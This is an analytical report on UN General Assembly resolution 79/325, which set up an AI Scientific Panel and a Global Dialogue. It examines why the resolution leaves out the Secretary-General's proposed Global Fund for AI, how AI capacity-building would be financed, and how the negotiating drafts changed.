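# The 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on AI governance (A/RES/79/325) and the financing of AI capacity-building

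## The request for AI financing and the Secretary-General's answer

On 26 August 2025 the United Nations (UN) General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up two bodies concerned with artificial intelligence (AI). One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to summarise AI research every year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which governments and other interested parties discuss how to govern the technology. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), does not create a fund to help poorer countries with AI or mention the proposal for one that was before the Assembly at the time.

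That omission matters because governments had asked for the proposal. In the Global Digital Compact, agreed in September 2024, they called for the Panel, the Dialogue and a report on ways to pay for AI capacity-building, which means helping countries obtain the skills, computing power, data, models and policies they need to use, adapt and govern AI. Secretary-General António Guterres delivered that report on 2 July 2025, proposing a Global Fund for AI of $1 billion to $3 billion. Eight weeks later, under the same agenda item as the report, the Assembly acted on the Panel and the Dialogue but not on the fund.

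### What the Assembly can and cannot decide

Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can create bodies such as the Panel, give tasks to the Secretary-General and approve the UN's regular budget, to which every member state must pay an assessed share. It cannot oblige a government to pay into a voluntary fund, and it has no authority over companies or foundations. If the Assembly created a Global Fund for AI, the fund would have no money until a donor chose to contribute.

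Some of its drafting terms directly affect funding. When the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, must carry out a task "within existing resources", it gets no new money for it. When the Assembly "takes note of" a report, it records that the report exists without approving or rejecting it. A report submitted "for consideration" does not oblige governments to vote on anything.

Each General Assembly session runs from one September to the next, and the 79th ended in September 2025. A report dated 2 July 2025 therefore met a deadline set for that session, but governments had only about ten weeks to consider it before the session closed.

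### How a fund became a request for options

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia ran the Compact negotiations. Their opening text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* zero draft of 1 April 2024, asked the Secretary-General to establish a fund for AI and emerging technologies under his own authority. It set a target of $100 million in voluntary public, private and philanthropic contributions at the fund's launch in 2025.

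Later drafts weakened the commitment. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* revision 2 (2024), of 26 June, kept the request for a fund but omitted the sum, and gave the Secretary-General 12 months to report on progress. By 11 July, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) had replaced the fund with an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options" for the Assembly. That draft went out under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a government objects by a deadline. Governments objected, according to Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), so the text stayed open. The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a policy brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, records that financing remained a key point of discussion throughout.

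The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), 39 people serving in a personal capacity, made its own proposal in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It launched this final report on 19 September 2024, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute, three days before the Assembly adopted the Compact. The fifth of the report's seven recommendations was a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would take money and gifts in kind from public and private sources. It would pay for shared computing for developers in countries without their own, for data sets and model repositories, and for tools to test models for safety.

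The members wrote that a "relatively modest fund" could provide enough shared computing to train small and medium-sized models for uses such as teaching farmers in their own language. They did not intend to guarantee access to computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to acquire. They wanted the fund to have an independent governance structure, with a board drawn from governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies, and they cited Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as bodies to learn from. They named no sum in their section on the fund.

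The final Compact refers to this recommendation without adopting it. Its paragraph 63, which the UN reproduces on its *Objective 5.9* tracking page, asks the Secretary-General to consult potential contributors and the UN system and to develop "innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building". These options had to take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund, be "complementary to relevant United Nations funding mechanisms", and go to the Assembly for consideration at its 79th session.

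Each term narrows what governments agreed to. "Innovative" points to sources beyond ordinary aid budgets, "voluntary" rules out assessed contributions, and "complementary" means that new financing would not replace the UN's existing funds. Most importantly, governments asked for options, so the Secretary-General can meet the request by submitting them, even if no fund ever opens. The day after the Compact's adoption, Euronews (2024) reported that the Compact called on governments and companies to contribute to a global AI fund, but paragraph 63 contains no such call.

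### Five tiers and a minimum

The Secretary-General's answer, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) (the financing report), first groups countries' needs into foundations (computing power, data, models and skills) and enablers (a national AI strategy and international cooperation). In 2024, 59 per cent of member states had no national AI strategy; among the least developed countries, the figure was 84 per cent. The report then sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, because the money a country can realistically attract depends on its progress so far.

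| Tier | Name | Typical situation | Realistic sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | Mostly no national strategy; weak electricity and internet; scarce data and expertise | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
| 1 | AI experimenters | Often a strategy; basic computing in universities or government; first pilots in health, education or farming | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
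| 2 | AI ready | National data centres or computing clusters; start-ups emerging | Development finance, patient investors, mixes of public and private money |
| 3 | AI-enabled | AI in wide use across the public and private sectors; stable energy and connectivity | Development finance, patient investors, mixes of public and private money |
| 4 | AI developers | Own foundation models, frontier research and large domestic computing capacity | Private equity and debt |

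According to the report, tiers 0 and 1 will probably consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. These three UN categories overlap and together cover 92 member states. The report does not assign individual countries to tiers.

To leave tier 0, a country needs what the Secretary-General calls a "minimum irreducible" AI capacity. This consists of a basic level of skills, computing power, data and reusable models, plus a national strategy and some international collaboration. With this capacity, a government could pilot AI in public services, write informed rules for it, build data sets in local languages and give trained people a reason to stay. It could also take part in negotiations on AI standards with some technical knowledge of its own. The Secretary-General expects this minimum to be of similar scale across countries,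 at least in the early stages, but his report does not estimate its cost.

Private investors do not fund the minimum because countries in tiers 0 and 1 usually lack robust digital infrastructure, which makes the expected return too low for the risk. Loans are extremely hard to get for the same reason. The Secretary-General therefore argues that public grants should pay for the minimum, which would make a country eligible for development finance, and that demand for new infrastructure would follow as the country approached tier 2. The report cites no country that has already followed this sequence.

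### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The fund would pool voluntary contributions and spend them first in tier 0 countries, and in tier 1 countries where appropriate. The Secretary-General estimated that an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion could move "a cohort of countries" from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years and help some of them towards tier 2. He proposed a time limit, benchmarks and an exit strategy for when the fund had met its goals. The report gives neither a cost per country nor the number of countries in the cohort, so it is unclear how he arrived at the range.

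An administrative agent would hold the money. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including recipient representatives, would make operational decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposed investments, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a voice "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The fund would publish its contributions and decisions. This design is somewhat closer to an ordinary UN trust fund than to the independent structure the Advisory Body had in mind.

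Governments and philanthropies would provide the core of the money, with development banks as partners and companies as a possible further source. Recipients would get conventional grants or grants that depend on results, like those of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which ties its payments to targets and has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002.

Divided equally among the 92 vulnerable states, $1 billion would give each about $11 million and $3 billion about $33 million, before administrative costs. The Secretary-General had a smaller group in mind, so actual grants could be larger. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence knew of a company in the global South that spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a large language model. Even with the largest version of the fund, an equal share would cover less than half of that.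 It could pay for training courses, data collection and rented computing to adapt existing models, which is roughly what the minimum capacity consists of.

### Other ways to raise the money

The most novel proposal is a voluntary transaction contribution. A consortium of large technology platforms would donate a tiny percentage of the value of "relevant technology transactions", for example 0.01 to 0.05 per cent. The report does not define these transactions or name a company willing to join.

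To raise $1 billion at 0.05 per cent, the consortium would need $2 trillion of transactions; at 0.01 per cent it would need $10 trillion. For $3 billion, the figures are $6 trillion and $30 trillion. The report cites as a precedent the air-ticket charge of Unitaid, a global health agency, which has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that rate, raising $1 billion would take between seven and eight years, well beyond the fund's two to four. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because governments impose the ticket charge and passengers have to pay it, while the Secretary-General's version depends on companies donating year after year.

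Exchanges for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies could make similar small donations. The remaining options borrow from development finance:

- AI development bonds would bring future donations forward. In the vaccine scheme that serves as the model, donor governments sign legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. It still needs donors who will commit themselves by law.
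- In a debt swap, a creditor government cancels part of a country's debt and the debtor spends an equivalent amount on AI infrastructure, skills and institutions. The debtor has to find that money in its own budget, and the report adds that such swaps need safeguards against adverse outcomes.
- Co-financing would combine the fund's grants with loans from development banks, so that each donated dollar supports a larger project. Part of the total is then debt.
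- Grants could also absorb some of the risk for private investors in local AI companies. The Secretary-General conceded that this is likely to work only once a country already has the minimum capacity.

Some of the listed options would do little for the poorest countries. Tier 0 countries are not yet ready for investment in local companies, and loans suit only countries that can borrow. The countries the fund would serve first would therefore depend mostly on grants from donors.

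### Coordination and help in kind

Two further parts of the answer do not depend on a fund. One is a platform where existing funders would coordinate, but which would not finance anything itself. Major donors could meet every quarter to compare planned commitments, agree on common measures of success and look for projects too large for any one of them to fund alone. Each would keep control of its own money. The United Nations' financing report cites the fragmentation among green and climate funds as the problem to avoid.

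The other part is in-kind help, consisting of cloud computing credits, training programmes, data sets and expert time. A matching service would direct these to countries that ask for them. Companies might offer services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and talent. For this part, the Secretary-General built on the Advisory Body's plan for a network of training and research centres. He invited member states to consider creating national centres and offering them to a UN-supported network, which was the only step he expressly invited them to consider. In the report, he described what a fund "could" do but did not ask the Assembly to make a decision about it.

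### Objections to a new fund

Governments raised the risk of duplication as soon as they saw the first draft of the Compact. At a consultation on 5 April 2024, for which Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) provides a machine-generated transcript, the European Union opposed new entities that would duplicate existing ones and asked what the proposed structures would add and cost. Japan wanted to use existing institutions first because the UN was short of cash. Even the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said that new mechanisms should fill real gaps because of their budgetary implications. These remarks concerned the draft's many new bodies in general. The fund itself drew both interest and questions about its added value, while the French-speaking group asked for another fund to combat digital illiteracy.

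The Secretary-General's reply draws on the Advisory Body. The UN already has a Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund with a section for digital projects, but that fund has trouble raising private money, has little AI expertise and does not always pay governments directly. A new fund would complement it. The reply is reasonable, but it does not explain why governments could not fix the existing fund instead. A voluntary fund would at least not draw on the regular budget, which addresses part of Japan's concern.

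Donor fatigue is the harder problem. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, has called for a moratorium on new concessional funds, which offer grants or cheap loans. The largest such funds get 60 to 97 per cent of their money from the same ten governments, and contributions to many of them have been flat for over a decade. In a separate analysis, the center described donors retreating from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has cut approved grants by nearly $1.5 billion. Neither text is about AI, but the Global Fund is one of the Secretary-General's models, and his proposal relies on governments and philanthropies for its core funding.

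The Secretary-General acknowledged the fiscal pressure but answered that cutting back on AI now would be short-sighted, because poor countries with AI capacity become new markets and the spending is an investment in shared prosperity. This argument gives donors a motive to pay but is not evidence that they will, and the report names no government or foundation that had offered to.

The Secretary-General made a similar criticism of earlier announcements. In 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to establish a $60 billion fund and the European Union launched a €200 billion investment programme, but he wrote that several such announcements came without a clear source of funds. He added that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from recent international, regional and philanthropic initiatives. He offered a fund with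 global reach and the coordination platform as remedies. His argument about coverage is strong, but a global fund without named contributors would also lack a clear source of funds.

Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook*, an online commentary on the Compact, also objects to the reliance on business. It argues that private and philanthropic financing repeats an approach that failed to close the gap in internet access, since 5 per cent of the world's people have no mobile broadband coverage and another 38 per cent have coverage but do not use it. The financing report partly answers this objection by acknowledging that markets will not serve tiers 0 and 1 and by putting public money first.

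### Six steps from request to money

On the UN's *Objective 5.9* tracking page the financing request has a single milestone, the submission of the Secretary-General's report, and the UN has marked it "completed". That is accurate for the report and tells a country in tier 0 nothing about when money might arrive. Six steps separate the request from a result, and each leaves evidence that a reader can check:

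1. Request: governments ask for financing options. They did so in paragraph 63 of the Compact on 22 September 2024.
2. Report: the Secretary-General submits the options. He did so on 2 July 2025.
3. Consideration: the Assembly debates the report or, at the least, takes note of it in a resolution.
4. Decision: the Assembly, or the Secretary-General together with willing contributors, establishes a fund or adopts another of the options, and settles who will run it.
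5. Pledges: named contributors promise stated sums.
6. Disbursement: money reaches a recipient country and pays for training, data, computing power or staff there.

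## What resolution 79/325 says about money

Most of the resolution's twelve paragraphs set up two bodies and their rules. The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Their yearly summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe research findings but not tell governments what to do. They may also write briefs on particular themes.

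The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside an existing UN conference. In 2026 this is the AI for Good summit in Geneva, and in 2027 it is a forum on science and technology in New York. Two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

Paying for these bodies' staff, meeting rooms, interpreters and air fares is separate from paying for the computing power, data and training that poorer countries lack. In August 2025, the Secretariat estimated that the part of the new work it could price would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026, according to the machine-generated transcript of the adoption meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). A government could cover that whole estimate without paying anything towards AI capacity in another country. The smallest version of the proposed Global Fund for AI, at $1 billion, is 10,000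 times the upper figure.

### Paying for the Panel and the Dialogue

In paragraph 10, the UN General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to arrange Secretariat support for both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on capacities across the UN system. In practice, existing staff take on the extra work, as in the Dialogue's joint secretariat, which includes the Secretary-General's executive office (United Nations, 2026).

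The wording leaves some room for new money, although it sounds like a ban. Under rule 153 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, governments may not vote on a resolution that involves spending until the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, has had a chance to state the budgetary effect. The United Nations' *Overview of Programme Budget Implications process for the Main Committees* (2022), the Secretariat's guide for delegates, gives two conditions for such an effect: a binding verb, such as "requests" or "decides", and a new or expanded activity. It adds that "within existing resources" does not rule out a cost. Resolution 79/325 meets both conditions, because governments decided to convene a new yearly meeting and requested staff support for it.

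The Secretariat therefore read out a cost statement before the Assembly adopted the text. It put the cost for 2025 at $12,800, which it would try to absorb. It could not estimate the cost of the Panel's meetings, the yearly Dialogue or some later consultations between governments, because nobody had yet settled their timing, location and need for conference services. It might ask the Fifth Committee for additional money for 2026 through a "revised estimate", a request for funds beyond the proposed or approved budget. It also warned that its ability to do the work would depend on available cash, including voluntary contributions. The United Kingdom called it regrettable that governments could not have full clarity on the costs, and said it wanted them contained.

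UN budget specialists have worried about the phrase for decades. The Assembly's advisory committee on budget questions, in a report by the United Nations (1999), recorded that such limits had made it difficult to carry out the tasks concerned. It stressed that the Secretariat must tell governments accurately whether it has enough resources for a new activity. The Assembly endorsed the committee's conclusions in the UN General Assembly's *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for the biennium 2000-2001* (2000), and asked the Secretary-General not to leave posts vacant on purpose as "a cushion" for absorbing the costs of such activities. If a department leaves a job unfilled to pay for a new task, another programme loses a member of staff.

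The phrase can also determine the outcome of a budget debate. At the 2005 World Summit, governments asked for the office supporting the new Peacebuilding Commission to draw its staff from existing resources. The Fifth Committee later concluded that the office should get no additional appropriation at that stage, according to a United Nations press summary.

The Panel's main risk is having too few staff. Its forty experts, most of whom presumably keep their other jobs, have to synthesise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI every year, and they need people to search the literature, organise meetings and edit drafts. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, wrote that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has a central role in supporting both bodies, had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on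 voluntary funding. Even an approved budget does not guarantee cash, since in 2026 the United Nations still named unpaid, partial and late contributions as the root cause of its chronic cash crisis.

In paragraph 11, the Assembly encourages governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to support the two bodies through voluntary contributions, and specifically mentions travel support for participants from developing countries. Although the paragraph obliges nobody to contribute, the Secretariat relied on it when calculating the costs. It left out travel and daily allowances for Panel members, Dialogue participants and experts because it assumed that donors would cover them.

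Attendance will probably be unequal, because wealthy governments can pay for their own travel, while officials and researchers from least developed countries may have to find a sponsor or stay at home. Sponsors also influence who speaks when they choose whom to support. As a remedy, the Group of 77 and China had requested dedicated fellowships for participants from developing countries, and Iran told the Assembly that it regretted their loss. Holding the Dialogue alongside an existing conference helps somewhat, because some officials would be in Geneva or New York anyway.

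Voluntary funding still has advantages. It can start without a negotiation over the regular budget, and it lets companies and foundations contribute, which assessed shares do not. It also means that governments that do not want the new bodies do not have to pay for them. Argentina dissociated itself from the entire resolution, but it would still have to pay its share of any addition to the regular budget.

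However, in its resolution on the 2000–2001 budget, the UN General Assembly restated the principle that the regular budget should pay for the UN's core functions. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether a panel with a three-year term is a core function. The Panel's independence seems a stronger reason for regular funding than the amount of money involved, because the Panel will assess the effects of a technology sold by some of the companies that the Assembly has encouraged to contribute.

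The Assembly's main safeguard is that contributions must be public, so anyone can compare the list of donors with the Panel's findings or with the list of people whose travel the donors paid for. Paragraph 2 also requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed. However, the resolution does not cap one donor's share, exclude any type of donor or set a deadline for publication. Mishra and Manger wanted clear and consistent criteria for vetting outside money, which would stop some contributions before they arrived, whereas publication only lets others object afterwards.

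### Paying for AI capacity in developing countries

Two passages deal with AI capacity-building. The first, paragraph 4(b), lists "capacity gaps" among seven subjects for the Dialogue. Participants are to discuss how "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms" can support capacity-building, wider access to AI applications, and high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries.

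Paragraph 4(b) directs the discussion towards "existing" mechanisms. The Advisory Body had concluded in 2024 that no existing global fund had the scale and mandate for the investment required, and the Secretary-General had repeated that finding in the financing report. Participants can still propose a new fund, since the list of subjects is open-ended and the co-chairs choose the main topics. But the Dialogue ends in a co-chairs' summary, which cannot establish a fund or commit a donor, so any proposal would still need a decision elsewhere.

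In paragraph 9, the Assembly encourages the UN's agencies, funds and programmes, "within their respective mandates and resources", to take the work of the Panel and the Dialogue into account when they help countries with AI. It suggests research, mapping, reports on progress and challenges, and assistance tailored to a country's needs.

This could improve how agencies spend the money they have. If the Panel found, for example, that a certain kind of training had little effect, an agency could change its courses. The paragraph does not give agencies more to spend, although the United Nations' financing report had just concluded that programmes already under way would benefit from "increased and sustained financing". The programmes it named included the International Telecommunication Union's AI Skills Coalition and the UN Development Programme's assessments of countries' AI readiness.

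In paragraph 9, the Assembly encourages agencies to report on progress in capacity-building in general, but does not require them to and names no deadline or recipient. An agency could follow the suggestion fully without publishing how much money countries had asked for or received.

Neither passage creates a fund, sets a financial target, records a pledge or requires anyone to report on finance. Taken with paragraphs 10 and 11, they leave the two bills in different positions:

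| Paragraph | What it covers | Where the money comes from | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Staff support for the Panel and the Dialogue | Existing UN resources, with a possible later budget request | The Secretary-General must arrange support |
| 11 | Running the two bodies, including travel | Voluntary public and private contributions | None to give; gifts must be public |
| 4(b) | Discussion of capacity gaps | No new source; existing mechanisms | None to fund anything |
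| 9 | Capacity-building by UN agencies | The agencies' own resources | None; the Assembly encourages action |

Speakers at the adoption meeting also meant different things by capacity-building. The European Union said the Panel and the Dialogue would themselves build capacity by spreading knowledge and experience, with particular benefits for developing countries. Iran called on developed countries to honour their commitments on financing for development, technology transfer and capacity-building. The resolution makes a start on capacity-building as the European Union defines it but provides none in Iran's sense, because a scientific summary does not fund computing clusters or teachers' salaries.

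### Did the Assembly defer the financing question?

Saying that the Assembly "deferred" financing to a later session could be misleading, because in UN practice deferral usually means a decision to take a matter up at another time. The United Nations' guide to its budget committee, *Administrative & Budgetary (Fifth Committee)*, lists the difference between "deferral" and "no action" among its frequently asked questions.

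Resolution 79/325 contains no clause that defers AI financing to the 80th session or any other date. Its preamble recalls six earlier resolutions, including the one that contains the Global Digital Compact, but the text does not cite or take note of the financing report.

Before turning to AI at the same meeting, delegates explained their positions on an oral decision that carried the negotiations on Security Council reform into the next session. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes speakers welcoming that decision. The decision shows, by comparison, that the Assembly could postpone a subject explicitly.

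After the last speech on AI, the Assembly agreed to conclude its consideration of agenda item 123, under which the Secretary-General had submitted the financing report. This did not rule out further discussion of the proposal. The Assembly had closed the item on Security Council reform in the same way that morning, and those negotiations were to continue under a decision that provided for them. The resolution on AI made no such provision for the financing options, so any deferral was implicit. Supporters of a fund therefore have no agreed date for discussing it and have to persuade other governments to reopen the subject.

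The Assembly was quite specific about other dates:

- A launch meeting for the Dialogue was to take place during the Assembly's high-level week in September 2025. Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, addressed it on 25 September.
- The first full Dialogue was to follow in Geneva in 2026. It took place in July, as IISD reported.
- The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. Under paragraph 8, its co-chairs will hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance.
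- Those understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may then decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue.

Governments could raise financing at several of these points. The review is the most natural occasion, because the request for financing options is part of the Compact. But the resolution does not put finance on the review's agenda, and the review will come at least two years after the financing report.

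One explanation for the omission is that finance was outside the resolution's subject. The title covers only the terms of reference and working arrangements of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Compact dealt with financing options in a separate request to the Secretary-General. The timing also supports this explanation. Consultations began in January 2025, and the co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, had issued a first draft and three revisions before 2 July, the date of the report, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. According to a note on its first page, the report reached the UN's document services after the deadline for technical reasons. The Group of 77's statement at the adoption (2025) names "robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions" as the bloc's first priority but does not mention a fund or the report.

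The other explanation is that governments avoided the subject. Despite the resolution's title, they included a paragraph on capacity-building by UN agencies, which goes beyond the working arrangements of two bodies. A fourth revision followed on 17 July and the final text in August, so they had time to add a sentence taking note of the report, which would not have committed anyone to a fund. They may have left it out to avoid an argument about money, but an oversight or a strict view of the resolution's scope would explain the omission equally well.

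The drafting history could help decide between these explanations. If governments removed a paragraph on finance from an early draft after objections, they avoided the matter. If nobody proposed one, the resolution's narrow scope becomes a more likely explanation. Written proposals from delegations would be better evidence than speeches at the adoption, when governments had already accepted the compromise. If governments left finance out only because it belonged elsewhere, they could be expected to take up the report in another resolution or debate. If they did not do so in the 80th session either, the title of resolution 79/325 could no longer explain why the Assembly had not addressed finance.

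## How the drafts changed and what governments wanted

The drafts of resolution 79/325 from February, March, June and July 2025 contain no fund for AI, and the other two, from May and August, are very unlikely to have contained one. Over eight months of talks, governments did change what the text promised on capacity-building and who would pay for the staff of the Panel and the Dialogue.

The President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators in November 2024, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They chaired the meetings, collected proposals and wrote each new draft, so they largely decided which proposals each draft included. They could not impose a text, and they sought one that no government would block. The timeline on the United Nations' *Panel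 y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* page lists three consultations with governments before the first full draft (the "zero draft"), five readings of that draft, three readings of revision 1 and one consultation on revision 2.

### The wording on money and capacity

| Text (2025) | Capacity-building | Support for the Panel and the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Panel to start research on gaps; Dialogue to share programmes | A secretariat within the UN; no source of money |
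| Zero draft, 19 March | Panel to identify gaps; Dialogue to share programmes | Secretary-General to "operationalize a Secretariat" using three named UN bodies; voluntary contributions |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Dialogue to share information on existing programmes and identify gaps | The same three UN bodies named |
| Revision 2, 4 June | "Capacity gaps", as a subject for the Dialogue | Support within existing resources, no UN bodies named; voluntary contributions, including for travel |
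| Revision 3, 24 June | Longer clause on existing mechanisms, AI applications and computing; new paragraph on UN agencies | Still within existing resources, but the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI is named; contributions must be public |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Same clause; agencies now only encouraged to act | As in revision 3 |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As in revision 4 | As in revision 4 |

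Under the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Panel was to "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps". The zero draft reduced this to identifying the gaps. In its comments on that draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), which represents business, argued that any analysis of capacity-building should be based on existing initiatives, to avoid duplication, and that the Panel should report successful efforts as well as gaps.

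By revision 2, the Panel's job was to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and capacity gaps had become one of six subjects for the Dialogue. It is unclear whether business comments caused the change. The change disadvantaged supporters of a fund, because a Panel required to study the gaps might have worked out what different groups of countries need. The financing report gave no cost per country, and donors would presumably want one before committing money. The Panel can still choose capacity-building as the theme of a brief, but the resolution does not require it to.

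Support for the two bodies shrank at the same time. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators requested a secretariat drawing on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, its telecommunications agency and its education, science and culture agency. Revision 2 dropped all three names. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, thought this allowed for more flexible implementation (*Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). Dropping the names also made it harder to hold any one office responsible for the work. Revision 3 named the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI but did not restore the three original bodies. Revision 2 also introduced the limit to existing resources. In their letter of 4 June, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), described the draft as a mix of governments' edits and their own "bridging proposals"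 for areas of disagreement. They did not say which government had asked for the limit.

Three weeks later, in revision 3, the co-facilitators gave developing countries more text on capacity-building by expanding "capacity gaps" into the full clause that is now paragraph 4(b). They probably copied the clause from a text that governments had already agreed, most likely the Global Digital Compact, since it spells out "artificial intelligence" every time while the neighbouring clauses use "AI". Reusing agreed language is a common way to avoid a new argument. But the co-facilitators did not include the Compact's separate request for "innovative voluntary financing options" to pay for capacity-building.

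Revision 3 also added a paragraph on UN agencies, which revision 4 rewrote. In revision 3, the Assembly "decides" that the work of the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute", together with UN agencies, to international cooperation on capacity-building. In revision 4, it "stresses" that their work will improve capacity-building and "encourages" agencies to take it into account. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) described the new wording as stronger. The new wording is clearer, since the sentence in revision 3 was barely grammatical, but it is less binding. "Decides" is one of the verbs that can trigger a budget estimate under UN rules, and "encourages" sets no requirement that agencies could fail to meet. Both versions limited agencies to their own mandates and resources, so neither would have given them new money.

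### Whether a fund was ever in the text

The drafts contain no evidence that governments deleted a proposal for a fund. The elements paper, the zero draft and revisions 2, 3 and 4 contain neither a fund nor a request to consider one. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary of revision 1, describes the new bodies and the Dialogue's tasks in detail and mentions no financing proposal. A summary can miss a minor clause, but it would probably have mentioned a fund, which would have been among the most newsworthy items in the draft.

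The Assembly's President attached revision 5, in a file dated 1 August, to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) on the final draft. Neither revision 4, fifteen days earlier, nor the draft that Yang submitted on 18 August contains a fund, so if revision 5 contained one, governments would have had to add it and remove it again within about a month. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) compares the final text with revision 4 and lists a change to the Dialogue's outcome, not to funding, as the most significant.

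A government may have proposed a fund that never appeared in any draft. The co-facilitators wrote in their letter of 28 February (United Nations, 2025) that the elements paper brought together the main points of convergence, so a proposal from a few delegations, or one that major donors opposed, could have been left out at that stage.

Timing is a simpler explanation for the later drafts. Revision 3 came out eight days before the financing report and revision 4 fifteen days after it. The official timeline lists no consultation after 11 June. In mid-June, the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital wrote in its commentary *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that it expected the last informal round the following week. Delegations therefore seem to have finished their scheduled discussions before they could read the Secretary-General's proposal.

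Governments could still react when Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández sent out revision 4 on 17 July, under a silence procedure that expired at 1 p.m. the next day. A government that wanted a sentence on the financing report would have had to object to a text that the co-facilitators already called final. The text was reopened and a fifth revision followed, but the capacity clause and the paragraph on agencies remained unchanged. The reopening shows that governments could still get changes on points they cared about enough, and a reference to the financing report was apparently not one of them.

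The dispute over the Dialogue's outcome indirectly affected financing. Revision 3 provided for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance before the 2027–28 review of the Compact. Revision 4 replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration, which became consultations on "common understandings" in the adopted text. Supporters of a fund could have proposed one in a resolution, and the Assembly could have used the resolution to make a request to the Secretary-General. Common understandings can include support for financing but are a weaker basis for demanding it.

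### Comments from civil society

Civil society groups focused on independence and participation. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven organisations and three academics and policy experts wrote that the zero draft gave governments too much control over the Panel. On funding, they warned that experts would have little incentive to work unpaid unless the Panel was truly independent, and that without "mechanisms for representation and resourcing" the new bodies could reinforce existing inequalities of power.

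These points concern who can afford to take part. An academic at a well-funded university can give weeks of unpaid work to a UN panel more easily than a colleague who depends on consultancy income, and well-funded organisations can more easily send staff to New York or Geneva. The letter did not request a fund for computing power or training in poorer countries. Global Partners Digital, one of its signatories, likewise asked for adequate resources for civil society engagement.

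The groups had some success on other matters. They wanted experts to keep disclosing their interests after appointment, and the final text requires this. They also objected to holding the first Dialogue in New York in September 2025, partly because of the risks to activists from developing countries, and governments moved the first full meeting to Geneva. The only resources the adopted text offers are travel support from voluntary donors.

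### What developing countries asked for

The Group of 77 and China pressed for capacity-building from the first meeting to the last. In a statement on 17 January, the group pointed to the lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills in many developing countries, especially the least developed. It argued that AI could speed up development or widen the digital divide, depending on whether countries were ready to use it. This is a strong argument for public money, because a country without reliable connections or trained staff gains little from a right to take part in discussions about AI. However, the group did not request any financing in the statement.

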